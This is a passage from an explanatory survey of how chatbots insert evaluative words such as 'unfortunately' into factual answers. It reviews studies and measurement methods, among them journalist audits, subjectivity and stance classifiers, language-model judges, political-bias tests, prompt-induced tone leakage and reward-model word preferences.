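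The paper is inconsistent about how much softening occurs. Its results section reports less intense anger and fear than in the original posts, but its discussion section says both increased in most cases. The statistical table that should settle this seems to contain an error. The seven rows of results for Reddit reappear for Twitter under different emotions. For example, anger on Reddit has the same results as disgust on Twitter in all eight comparisons. At least one set of labels is almost certainly wrong, so the percentages for Gemma are better evidence than the tests of intensity.

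A more basic problem is that Xu and colleagues compared each reply with the post it answered, and had no human replies to the same posts. People who answer an angry stranger may also be calmer than the stranger, or they may be angrier, so this comparison doesn't show whether the models were more restrained than people would be.

### How the task changes the result

These findings are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because each study measured the model against something different. Suppose that a model writes two attitude markers per 1,000 words whatever the task. British students who write three will make it look restrained. Learners of English who write one will make it look emotional, because revising their drafts brings them closer to its own style. The difference between the two results would then come entirely from the people. (These numbers are invented, and real models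 probably do vary with the task.)

How often a model uses evaluative words also depends on its instructions. Someone who asks for a revision usually wants a stronger text, and adding "crucial" or "remarkable" is an easy way to make a claim sound stronger. A model that writes an academic essay from scratch has no draft to improve and follows the genre's impersonal conventions. When a model replies to an angry post, it is addressing another person, and a calm tone is often safer. The instructions don't explain why the model learned these habits, which could come from its training text or from later training on people's preferences.

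A factual answer partly resembles each of these tasks. The model writes it from scratch, in reply to someone, but often draws on web pages it found through a search, which makes the task partly revision. So neither the essay studies nor the revision studies are a safe basis for predicting even whether models use evaluative words more or less often than people in factual answers.

### Judgements in answers about the news

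The best available count of evaluation in real chatbot answers comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a project by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. It is closer to ordinary use than the statistical reports that Balani and Panda collected. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions taken from real search queries, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and 271 journalists rated the answers.

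One of the ratings was for "editorialization", which the EBU and BBC define as adding words that imply a point of view or value judgement not found in the cited source. Of the 2,221 answers that used or referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 141 (6%) had a significant problem of this kind. Another 305 had a lesser one, for a total of about 20%. The rate of significant problems was 11% for Gemini, 7% for Perplexity, 4% for ChatGPT and 3% for Copilot.

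Some of the examples are clearly leakage. When asked how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs, ChatGPT described the methods as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which hadn't used either word. In an answer about climate change, ChatGPT mentioned "positive developments". Dutch evaluators objected that people who consider climate measures inadequate or harmful wouldn't call them positive.

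But the 6% isn't a leakage rate. The journalists compared each answer with its source, so an answer that copied "worrying" from a news story without attribution could pass, even though that is leakage. They also marked down answers that attributed somebody else's opinion to the broadcaster, which can happen without any evaluative word. And some questions asked for a judgement, such as "Is climate change getting better?", which is hard to answer without calling something better or worse.

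The judges may also have applied different standards. The share of answers with significant editorialization ranged from 2% to 15% across broadcasters, a wider range than across assistants. Public broadcasters have strong rules on impartiality, so their journalists may notice words that most readers would accept.

This study had no human comparison either. The journalists could have rated their own newsrooms' explainers, without bylines, against the sources those explainers used. Reporters also write "worrying" and "controversial", and the study can't rule out that 6% of their explainers have the same problem, which would make the assistants no worse than the press.

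### Choosing a fair comparison

Wu and colleagues explain that a word's raw frequency isn't enough to show that a model overuses it, because some repetition serves a purpose, as when a technical answer repeats a technical term or a reply to bad news includes some reassurance. They recommend comparing model text with human writing for a similar purpose and audience. The human writing should also cover the same topics, since people have more reason to write "unfortunately" about famines than about chess openings.

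Whether chatbots seem to use more or fewer evaluative words than people in factual answers could depend on which human writing they are compared with. Wikipedia's rules discourage "unfortunately", so a chatbot that used it in 1% of answers would look opinionated beside an encyclopedia. A librarian answering the same questions by email probably uses the word quite often, for example to explain that a book is out on loan, so the same chatbot would look dry by comparison. The librarian is the better match in most cases, because a chatbot is also replying to someone who asked a question. But if the user asks for an encyclopedia-style summary, the encyclopedia is the right standard.

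The comparison also depends on whether the rate is per answer or per word. Suppose a person's answers average 100 words and a model's average 400, and both use "unfortunately" once in every 20 answers. Both then use it in 5% of answers. Per 1,000 words, however, the person's rate is 0.5 and the model's is 0.125, four times lower only because the model's answers are longer. For someone who asks a chatbot one question at a time, the rate per answer is more relevant.

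Wu and colleagues propose measuring two rates per answer. The first is the share of answers in which a word occurs at all. The second is the share in which it occurs and an annotator judges at least one use to be unnecessary or inappropriate. In a sample of $N$ answers:

$$I = \frac{\text{answers containing the word}}{N}, \qquad U = \frac{\text{answers with an unwarranted use of the word}}{N}$$

Suppose 12 of 200 answers contain "unfortunately". Five are refusals, three report a campaigner's disappointment, and four judge a fact that the user only wanted stated. Then $I$ is 6%, but $U$, which counts only the last four, is 2%. $U$ is the figure that matters here, and it is close to a leakage rate. A search tool can calculate $I$ in seconds, but calculating $U$ requires people to read the answers and agree on what counts.

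No figures are available for how often current models use evaluative words in factual answers, or for how that compares with people. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed the models on offer from eight developers and found few comparable measurements of any wording habit in the newest releases. Much of what they found was individual users' impressions. For instance, one user on X preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash for advice because Flash felt moralizing, but the post didn't include the prompts or the answers.

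## Finding evaluation that word lists miss

A search for stance markers finds nothing in "The council caved in to the unions", though "caved in" judges the council. Programs that assess whole sentences can catch cases like this. Researchers use four main kinds, and each measures something different, so two can give different results for the same sentence without either being wrong. The table shows the result each would probably give for "Unfortunately, about 77% of voters rejected it", the example about the Swiss basic income.

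| Instrument | Input | Output | Swiss example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | A text | Positive, negative or neutral, often with a score | Negative | Treats bad news as a negative opinion |
| Subjectivity classifier | A sentence | Subjective or objective | Subjective | Misses opinions in plain wording |
| Stance detector | A text and a named target | For, against or neither | For the basic income | Infers a position from the facts reported |
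| Language model as judge | A text and written instructions | Whatever the instructions ask for | Depends on the instructions | Applies its own idea of the categories |

### Scoring a sentence with and without the word

A sentiment classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as positive or negative. The best ones classify more than 95% of sentences correctly on a widely used set of extracts from film reviews, but nearly all of those sentences express opinions. Factual answers are harder because the facts can be grim. A classifier scores "The earthquake killed 300 people" as negative, although the sentence evaluates nothing. "Fortunately, only 300 died" does evaluate, but it may be scored as mixed because it combines relief with death. Anyone using these scores to look for leakage would flag the first sentence and could miss the second.

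The solution is to score the sentence twice, with and without the suspect word, and take the difference:

$$\Delta = s(\text{with the word}) - s(\text{without the word})$$

As an invented example, suppose scores run from −1 to +1, and the Swiss sentence scores −0.60 with "unfortunately" and −0.35 without it. Then $\Delta$ is −0.25, which is the adverb's contribution, and the remaining −0.35 comes from the rejection itself. In "Fortunately, only 300 died", the analyst also has to test "only", because it implies that the number is low.

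A difference in probability can understate a word's effect when the probability is already near 0 or 1. Suppose "tragically" raises the probability that a sentence is negative from 0.95 to 0.98, and "unfortunately" raises it from 0.50 to 0.53 in a milder sentence. Both differences are 0.03, but the first probability had little room to rise. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, correct for this. On that scale, "tragically" adds 0.95 and "unfortunately" adds 0.12.

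The method shows that a word changes the tone, but not that the word evaluates anything. Changing "killed" to "affected" would make the earthquake sentence less negative, but it would also change the facts. So the analyst should remove a word only if the main claim stays intact without it. For a loaded noun such as "value-add", the result depends on which neutral replacement the analyst picks. The score also can't distinguish sympathy with the reader from the writer's own opinion.

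### Subjective and objective sentences

Subjectivity classifiers come closer to detecting leakage because they are meant to ignore whether the news is good or bad. Many researchers test them in CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking tools. The labelling rules come from *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles*, for which Antici, Galassi and colleagues (2023) labelled 1,049 sentences from 23 articles on controversial political topics.

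Under these rules, a sentence is subjective if its writer gives an opinion, is sarcastic, urges something, belittles someone or uses a figure of speech such as hyperbole to make a point. In one example, the writer calls it "a sad truth" that many villages in a region of Portugal are dying. That sentence is subjective even if the villages are dying, so the rules would presumably cover "sadly" too.

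The rules class authors' descriptions of their own feelings, such as "I was definitely surprised at how emotional I felt", as objective, on the grounds that authors are the best source on their own emotions. That makes sense for a newspaper column, but it could produce odd results for chatbots. "I felt sad reading about these villages" might be classed as objective and "Sadly, these villages are dying" as subjective, though few readers would consider the first more neutral.

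Direct quotations count as objective, and so does any other opinion that clearly belongs to someone other than the author. The rule is harder to apply without quotation marks. Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity in News*, a German sentence saying that the Green party can only keep pointing out that it would like to be more generous but "leider" (unfortunately) can't get its way. The annotators labelled the sentence subjective. But "leider" is part of what the Greens are pointing out, so the regret could be theirs, which would make the sentence objective under the rules.

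Antici and colleagues measured their annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.51 before the annotators discussed their labels, and discussion raised it to 0.83. The first figure is the better guide to how often two people would independently choose the same label. TextBlob, a tool that relies on a word list, scored −0.21 against the annotators, which is worse than chance.

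In a pilot, annotators who could see the surrounding article agreed less (0.38) than those who saw each sentence alone (0.53), possibly because opinionated sentences nearby made ambiguous ones look subjective. The final corpus therefore uses isolated sentences. Annotators in a study of leakage can't work from isolated sentences, because they need the user's question to know whether the user asked for a judgement.

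CheckThat! ranks systems by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of sentences given that label that deserve it) with recall $R$ (the share of sentences deserving the label that get it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average for the two classes. A system that called every English test sentence objective would be right 72% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.42. The best results in 2025 varied widely by language:

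| Language | Best macro-F1 | Annotator agreement | Training data in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Romanian | 0.81 | 0.30 | No |
| Italian | 0.81 | 0.53 | Yes |
| English | 0.81 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Polish | 0.69 | One annotator | No |
| Arabic | 0.69 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | One annotator | No |
| Greek | 0.51 | 0.36 | No |

The agreement figures use different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable. A lack of training data doesn't explain the pattern by itself, since Romanian had none and came second. In Arabic, the labels may be part of the problem. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, by the team that won the Arabic contest, reports that a rallying cry against "the enemy" was labelled objective and an announcement of a World Cup broadcast was labelled subjective.

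Journalists already use this kind of classifier. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes one that highlights subjective sentences on web pages, with an F1 of 0.78 for English. It would find many of the evaluative words in a chatbot's answer, but it would also flag judgements the user asked for.

### Stance toward a named target

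In stance detection, "stance" means a position for or against a named target, which is narrower than its meaning in Jiang and Hyland's research. Stance often differs from sentiment. "Unfortunately, about 77% of voters rejected it" is negative in tone but supports the basic income proposal, while "Fortunately, about 77% of voters rejected it" is positive in tone but opposes it. Stance also depends on the target, so the "Unfortunately" sentence is for the proposal but against the voters' decision.

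Milner and colleagues' tool includes a stance detector that labels YouTube comments as supporting, denying or questioning the video's title, or none of these. They don't report its accuracy. For factual answers, the main risk is that a detector mistakes a fact for a position. "The scheme would have cost 25 billion francs a year" sounds like an argument against the scheme, but a supporter could also write it.

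A detector also needs a baseline for neutral text. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) used each model's own writing as the reference. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten in response to neutral prompts.

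Three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then processed the passages. For each embedding model, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the 20 argued passages to find the direction that best separated the two sides. They then used it to place each neutral passage $x$ between them:

$$s(x) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-x \cdot \beta}} - 1$$

Here $\beta$ is the direction the classifier learned. A score near +1 means the passage resembles the model's case for the position, and a score near −1 means it resembles the case against. The researchers put the three sets of scores on a common scale, then averaged them to get the "neutral point" for that model, language and topic.

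To test the method, three people rated passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian from −2 (clearly against) to +2 (clearly for) without seeing its scores. For single passages, the correlation between ratings and scores was 0.31–0.37, compared with 0.64 between the two people who rated the English passages. For topic averages, it rose to 0.51–0.77. The method is therefore reasonable for comparing large groups of passages but of little use for judging a single answer.

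Only 12% of the total variation in neutral points was systematic. The other 88% came from differences between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, largely because the prompts were worded differently. The language of the prompt explained 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model explained 12%. Each language had just one translation of the prompts, so some of the language effect may come from the translator's choice of words.

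A neutral point can also move for reasons unrelated to neutrality. If a model's arguments against a position are cautious, its neutral passages may resemble them only because both are cautious. Amayuelas and colleagues found more hedging in the passages that argued against a position. In some of their neutral prompts, they also asked for an editorial, which invites opinion, unlike a factual question.

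### Language models as judges

A language model can apply almost any written definition of evaluation, including the definition of leakage, but how well it does so depends heavily on the instructions. The CEA-LIST team first asked GPT-4o-mini to sort English sentences with a one-line prompt. The model caught 67% of the subjective sentences, but only 32% of the sentences it flagged were subjective. Adding detailed rules raised the second figure to 46%. Adding six labelled examples as well raised it to 69%, and the model caught 60% of the subjective sentences. Researchers who want a model to find leakage should probably give it examples as well as a definition.

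Using judges from different companies reduces the risk that a model favours answers written in its own style. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), describes an audit that did this. Just before the US midterm elections, 160 people put the same questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). An answer could score 0 and still contain leakage, for example if it called low turnout "disappointing".

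Judges can disagree about how common a problem is but agree about where it is worst. In a second part of their study, Amayuelas and colleagues had three judges compare passages for and against the same position to see whether the model had helped both sides equally. The judges rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, so the strictest judge found about five times as many uneven pairs as the most lenient. But they agreed that the uneven pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change. A leakage rate from a single judge would be similarly uncertain, though the same judge could still help compare two models.

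### Judging which facts an answer includes

None of these instruments was designed to detect slant that comes from an answer's choice of facts, as in the earlier example about pensioners and young families. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, tried to measure this in systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. They compiled 1,907 questions about US politics, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from one article at a time, and another model split the answers into about 71,400 individual facts. Roughly 24,400 of these came from only one side's article.

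Panels of five people then considered 594 of the one-sided facts and voted on whether including each one could sway a reader. The share of votes gives a graded rating:

| Fact | Share who called it biased |
|---|---|
| "Netanyahu is 70 years old." | 0.00 |
| "Edward Gallagher had been demoted." | 0.20 |
| "The approach may be controversial." | 0.25 |
| "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy." | 1.00 |

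The ratings preserve differences that a yes-or-no label would hide. For example, "controversial" is often used to say that people disagree, but it can also suggest that something is suspect.

To label the remaining facts, Lai and colleagues gave a language model ten rated examples and asked it to predict the panel's vote, then adjusted the prediction slightly using a classifier of biased wording. They counted a fact as biased if the prediction reached 0.30. On facts held back for testing, the system's agreement with the panel's majority was 0.45 (Cohen's kappa), while a single panel member's agreement with the other four was about 0.35. The wording classifier's agreement on its own was 0.21, which suggests that biased facts are hard to recognise from their wording. Lowering the cutoff to 0.25 would have increased the number of facts counted as biased by about a third.

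Lai and colleagues then gave models all three articles at once. They report that the models selectively amplified biased facts from the right, but the evidence for this is weak. The four models they compared on the full set reproduced more of the right's biased facts than the centre's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but each gap was small enough to be due to chance. Several newer models reproduced the centre's biased facts most often.

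The models' selection of facts may matter more. In a comparison of eight models on 500 questions, answers included 41–66% of each side's biased facts but only 35–54% of the other facts. Every model included a larger share of the biased facts, whichever side they came from. The comparison is rough because the two percentages cover slightly different sets of questions, but it suggests that an answer drawn from balanced sources can still be more slanted than the sources as a whole.

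Their explanation of why some methods for reducing bias seemed to work is also doubtful. They say the answers mainly became shorter. One method cut biased facts as a share of all facts in the answer by two-thirds or more, yet the answers still included about as many of the available biased facts as before. If the answers had become shorter by dropping other facts, that share should have risen.

### OpenAI's test for opinions of the model's own

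OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a judge that looks directly for opinions the model presents as its own. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each. In the neutral version of one question, the user asks what role the US border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the most conservative version, the user says that the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

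The judge, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. For each kind, it lists the problems it finds and gives a score. It then scores the whole answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

The third kind, which OpenAI calls personal political expression, depends on whether the answer attributes the opinion to somebody else. "The bill is cruel" presents the opinion as the model's own, even without "I think", while "Critics of the bill consider it cruel" presents an outside view. "Unfortunately, the bill failed" should also count, because it attributes the regret to nobody else. It's unclear whether the judge would penalise a single adverb in an otherwise balanced answer. The test also covers only political bias,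 so it would not apply to "sadly" in an answer about an extinct frog.

OpenAI found that when bias appeared, its three most common forms were personal opinion, one-sided coverage and amplifying the user's slant. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. These scores measure severity under a strict rubric, and even OpenAI's reference answers scored above zero, so 0.107 doesn't mean that 10.7% of answers were biased.

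OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That is far below the 6% of news answers in which journalists found significant editorialization, but most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. OpenAI also used one of its own models as the grader and checked the grader's accuracy against reference answers that the company had written itself. People with different politics might have graded the answers differently.

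A critic on the site of NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objects that adding loaded language to a question changes the question, so the answers shouldn't be expected to match. The critic also points out that covering both sides isn't always unbiased, as with Holocaust denial. OpenAI's definition partly addresses the second point by requiring several views only where more than one is legitimate, but the judge then has to decide which views are legitimate.

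### Labelling the words in one answer

None of these instruments records everything needed to identify leakage, so a study would still need people to label at least a sample of answers. For each evaluative word, an annotator can record its valence, its target (what it judges), the evaluation holder (whose judgement it is), whether the user requested the judgement and whether the answer attributes the judgement to someone. A word is leakage if the judgement is neither requested nor attributed.

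Suppose a user asks, "What happened to the plan for a tram line, and was the public consultation any good?" The chatbot replies:

> Unfortunately, the council rejected the tram line in May. Campaigners called the decision shortsighted. The line would have cost a staggering £400 million. The consultation was thorough, with six public meetings.

| Word | Valence | Target | Evaluation holder | Requested? | Attributed? | Leakage? |
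|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfortunately | Negative | The rejection | Unclear, probably the writer | No | No | Yes |
| shortsighted | Negative | The decision | Campaigners | No | Yes | No |
| staggering | Negative | The cost | The writer | No | No | Yes |
| thorough | Positive | The consultation | The writer | Yes | No | No |

Of the two leaked words, "unfortunately" implies that losing the tram line was bad, while "staggering" makes rejecting it sound sensible. A stance detector that scored the whole answer might therefore call it neutral. A subjectivity classifier that followed the CheckThat! rules perfectly would flag the first, third and fourth sentences, although the user asked for the judgement in the fourth.

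Once two or more annotators have labelled the same answers independently, the researchers should first check whether they marked the same words, then measure agreement on each column separately. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two annotators each call 20 of 200 words leakage, but only 10 of these are the same words. They agree on 180 words (10 that both call leakage and 170 that neither does), so $p_o$ is 0.90. Since each says "leakage" 10% of the time, they would agree on $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$ of the words by chance. Kappa is then $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44. It is much lower than the raw agreement of 90% because most of that agreement comes from easy cases that nobody would call leakage.

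The choice of statistic can considerably change how much agreement there appears to be. Randolph's kappa always sets chance agreement between two labels at 50%, which would give 0.80 for the same result. Lai and colleagues reported 0.46 by Randolph's method for their panel, while Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for how rare the "biased" label was, gave 0.29 for the same votes. Leakage is probably rare too, so a study should report a statistic that adjusts for rarity.

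If annotators rate valence on a scale, a weighted kappa is better than an unweighted one because it counts near misses as partial agreement. The weighted kappa was 0.60 for Amayuelas and colleagues' two English raters, compared with 0.44 unweighted. Annotators will probably agree least on who holds the evaluation, so they should be able to answer "unclear".

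## The view that models copy these words from text and prompts

The simplest explanation for evaluative words in a chatbot's answers is that people use the same words in the same contexts. People often add "sadly" when they write about deaths, closures and extinctions, but rarely when they write about chess openings. A model has to learn this pattern to predict text well. On this view, "sadly" in a factual answer follows a convention of human writing and is no evidence of the model's own attitude.

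### One fact in two kinds of writing

The convention depends on the kind of text as well as on the fact. Suppose a base model is continuing a tribute in a local newspaper: "Maria Keller taught the violin to three generations of children in this town. She fell ill in March." Many tributes would go on with "Sadly", so the model might give that word a probability of 0.20. Now suppose the text is an encyclopedia entry: "Maria Keller (1941–2024) was a Swiss violinist. She fell ill in March 2024." Encyclopedias hardly ever comment on a death, so the probability of "Sadly" might be 0.001. (The person and the numbers are invented.) The model and the death are the same, so the model's attitude to the death can't explain why the word is 200 times likelier in the tribute.

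A user who asks "What happened to Maria Keller?" gives the model little sign of which kind of writing to follow. As a simplification, its prediction is then a weighted average of the two. If the question makes an encyclopedic answer 90% likely and a tribute 10% likely:

$$P(\text{Sadly}) = 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.20 \approx 0.021$$

If models copied these words from text and prompts, about one answer in 50 would open with "sadly". Most answers would be neutral in tone, and occasionally one would express sympathy that the user hadn't asked for.

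### How closely models keep to a text's style

If models copy the conventions of a text, they should keep to its style when they continue it. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested this with a collection of contemporary British writing, from news to romance fiction. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with the author's own. They measured style with 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, combined into six dimensions such as narrative versus non-narrative.

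An author's style also drifts within a text, so Milička and colleagues compared the models' drift with the difference between the two parts of the original texts. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B stayed about as close to the original as the author's own second part was to the first. Most chat models drifted further, despite instructions to continue in the same manner and style. In one memoir passage about hope, the base model kept the author's tone, while GPT-4.5 used many adjectives, such as "brave, grounding, life-giving".

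This is good evidence that a large base model can reproduce the conventions of almost any kind of English prose, presumably including when to write "sadly". But none of the six dimensions isolates evaluative adverbs. The closest measure is a dimension in a parallel Czech test that runs from attitudinal to factual writing. Most models shifted towards the factual end, so they probably expressed less attitude than the Czech authors. No fully working base model was available for Czech, so this result concerns models that had gone through later training.

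A factual question also gives a model much less to copy than 500 words of somebody's prose. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that when a model continues a long human text, the text already contains the patterns of its register (the variety of language that suits a situation), so the test mostly measures pretraining. They instead described a situation and had seven instruction-tuned models write for it. The models' texts differed measurably from human ones in all five registers tested, from spoken conversation to news reports. Using a chatbot is closer to this second set-up, so the chat model's own habits are more likely to show.

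### Tone that carries over from the prompt

A model can also copy from the prompt. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) showed that models can carry over the meaning of a word in the prompt, not just the word itself. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". They call this semantic leakage and found it in all 13 models they tested.

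Köprü and colleagues adapted the method for their experiments on expression leakage. They wrote 60 unfinished sentences and put a positive, a neutral or a negative sentence in front of each, which gave 180 prompts. They also generated a second set of 600 prompts automatically from web text. Then they ran 12 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on both sets. (The paper gives the models' range as 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but its results go down to 0.5 billion.)

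A sentiment classifier trained on tweets scored the first sentence of each completion. Let $l$ be the sentiment of the added sentence, and let $P[l]$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to that sentiment. Each pair of completions, with and without the added sentence, then scores:

$$EL = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_{\text{test}}[l] > P_{\text{control}}[l] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

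The leakage rate is the average over all the positive and negative additions. Suppose the completion of "Her passion is" has a 0.05 probability of being negative, and this rises to 0.12 when "I lost my keys on the way here" comes first. The pair scores 1. If the added sentence made no difference, the probability would go up about as often as it went down, so a rate of 0.5 means no leakage. (Gonen and colleagues score a tie as 0.5, whereas Köprü and colleagues score it as 0, but exact ties should be rare.)

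The rates ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. The third and sixth columns of figures come from a rerun in which Köprü and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to ignore irrelevant information:

| Model | Hand-written prompts: base | Tuned | Tuned, told to ignore | Automatic prompts: base | Tuned | Tuned, told to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
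| Llama 3B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The rate of 0.73 counts only the direction of each change, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.90. It doesn't mean that 73% of the completions were emotional. It also includes cases that went in the expected direction by chance. If the added sentence controlled the direction in a share $x$ of cases and the others were equally likely to go either way, then $x + (1-x)/2 = 0.73$, and $x$ is 0.46, slightly under half of the cases.

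Negative sentences had a stronger effect than positive ones, especially on base models. Köprü and colleagues suggest that negative wording carries stronger cues, but didn't test this. If the same were true in chat, a complaint at the start of a question would increase the use of "unfortunately" more than a cheerful remark would increase the use of "happily".

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate in four of the 12 comparisons, raised it in seven and left one unchanged, and most of the increases were on the automatic prompts. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information didn't reliably help either. The rate fell in four cases and rose in six, and the largest change was an increase, from 0.75 to 0.86. In the paper's introduction, reducing leakage through prompting is listed as a contribution, but the conclusion in the abstract and results section is that prompting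 can't reduce it. The figures support the abstract. The claim that larger models leak less holds for most of the table, but the rate barely changes with size for the base Llama models on the hand-written prompts.

### From sentence completions to factual answers

These results are weak evidence about factual answers from current chatbots. The models were small, and if leakage shrinks with size, it could be much weaker in leading models. Gonen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since GPT-4o showed clear semantic leakage, but their "school bus driver" example concerns topic, not tone.

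The task is also very different from answering a factual question. "Her passion is" has no correct ending, so the added sentence can influence everything that follows. In a question about a referendum, the tone of the prompt can affect only the wording around the factual answer.

Grim facts are a problem for this sentiment classifier too. After "She received an angry phone call", one Llama model wrote that the painting revealed "a dark secret about her husband's past". That counts as leakage, even though the sentence contains no comment like "sadly". The study also has no human completions for comparison. People who read two sentences in a row usually assume that they belong to the same story, so many would probably also follow an angry phone call with something unpleasant. If so, the model is following a storytelling convention, which fits the copied-habit view, but the word "leakage" wrongly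 suggests a malfunction.

Two studies of conversation come closer to ordinary use. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, of up to 70 billion parameters, take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues, so they could compare each reply with the one a person had actually given. In 79% of the combinations of model and dataset, the models reused significantly more words from the previous turn than the person had. Base models generally matched the other speaker's style more than instruction-tuned ones did. (Gonen and colleagues found the reverse for semantic leakage in Llama models, so the effect of tuning seems to depend on what the model is copying.)

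Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real conversations between users and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. For each word or class of words, Blevins calculated how much likelier it was in a reply when the other side had just used it:

$$P(\text{in reply} \mid \text{in previous message}) - P(\text{in reply})$$

ChatGPT repeated its users' words more than they repeated its words in all eight languages studied. In English, when a user wrote a common noun, the chance of that noun appearing in ChatGPT's reply rose by an average of 44 percentage points, compared with 14 points for users replying to ChatGPT. For function words such as articles and pronouns, the increases were 6.8 and 3.5 points.

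Some of this repetition is unavoidable, since an answer about tariffs has to mention tariffs. ChatGPT's replies are probably also longer than its users' messages, which gives them more room for repetition. Blevins didn't measure evaluative words, but the result for nouns matters for loaded terms. If a user asks when Congress introduced the "death tax", a model that repeats nouns will tend to use that term, which is what opponents call the estate tax. Models could also repeat loaded wording from retrieved documents.

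Models seem to echo emotional tone less often than words, at least in replies. Xu and colleagues found that models mostly softened angry posts. Bardol's *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) also reports that GPT-4 seldom gave negative answers to negatively worded questions, but this adds very little evidence. GPT-4 rated its own answers, and it rated whether each took an affirmative or negative position, not its tone, so a cheerful "no" would count as negative. The share of negative answers also differs between the paper's table (11.5%) and the text below it (14 out of 52, or 27%).

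### Word preferences that survive preference training

Another kind of evidence concerns how long habits from pretraining last. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the original model still affects the scores that the reward model gives.

They extended the earlier test, which asked reward models about the greatest thing ever, to 54 prompts about the best or worst thing. Of the ten reward models, those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever.

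Developers might have trained these models on different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. The shared preference data can't have created this gap. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave these words, before any instruction tuning.

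More data reduced the gap. With about 100,000 or more comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared. But a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both at that amount, and another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. (That developer used a method designed to preserve more of the original model, which may be the reason.)

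This supports one part of the copied-habit view, that word preferences from pretraining can persist through later training and even influence the scores that guide it. It is weaker support for the idea that those preferences come from human conventions, because Llama and Gemma were both trained on huge collections of text, much of it presumably from the same web, and still came to prefer different words. Differences in text selection could explain this, but the study didn't trace the preferences to particular documents. The experiment also doesn't show whether a preference for "unfortunately" over a neutral opening would last as long, since "love" and "freedom" are both positive words.

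### A score for how much a word has gained

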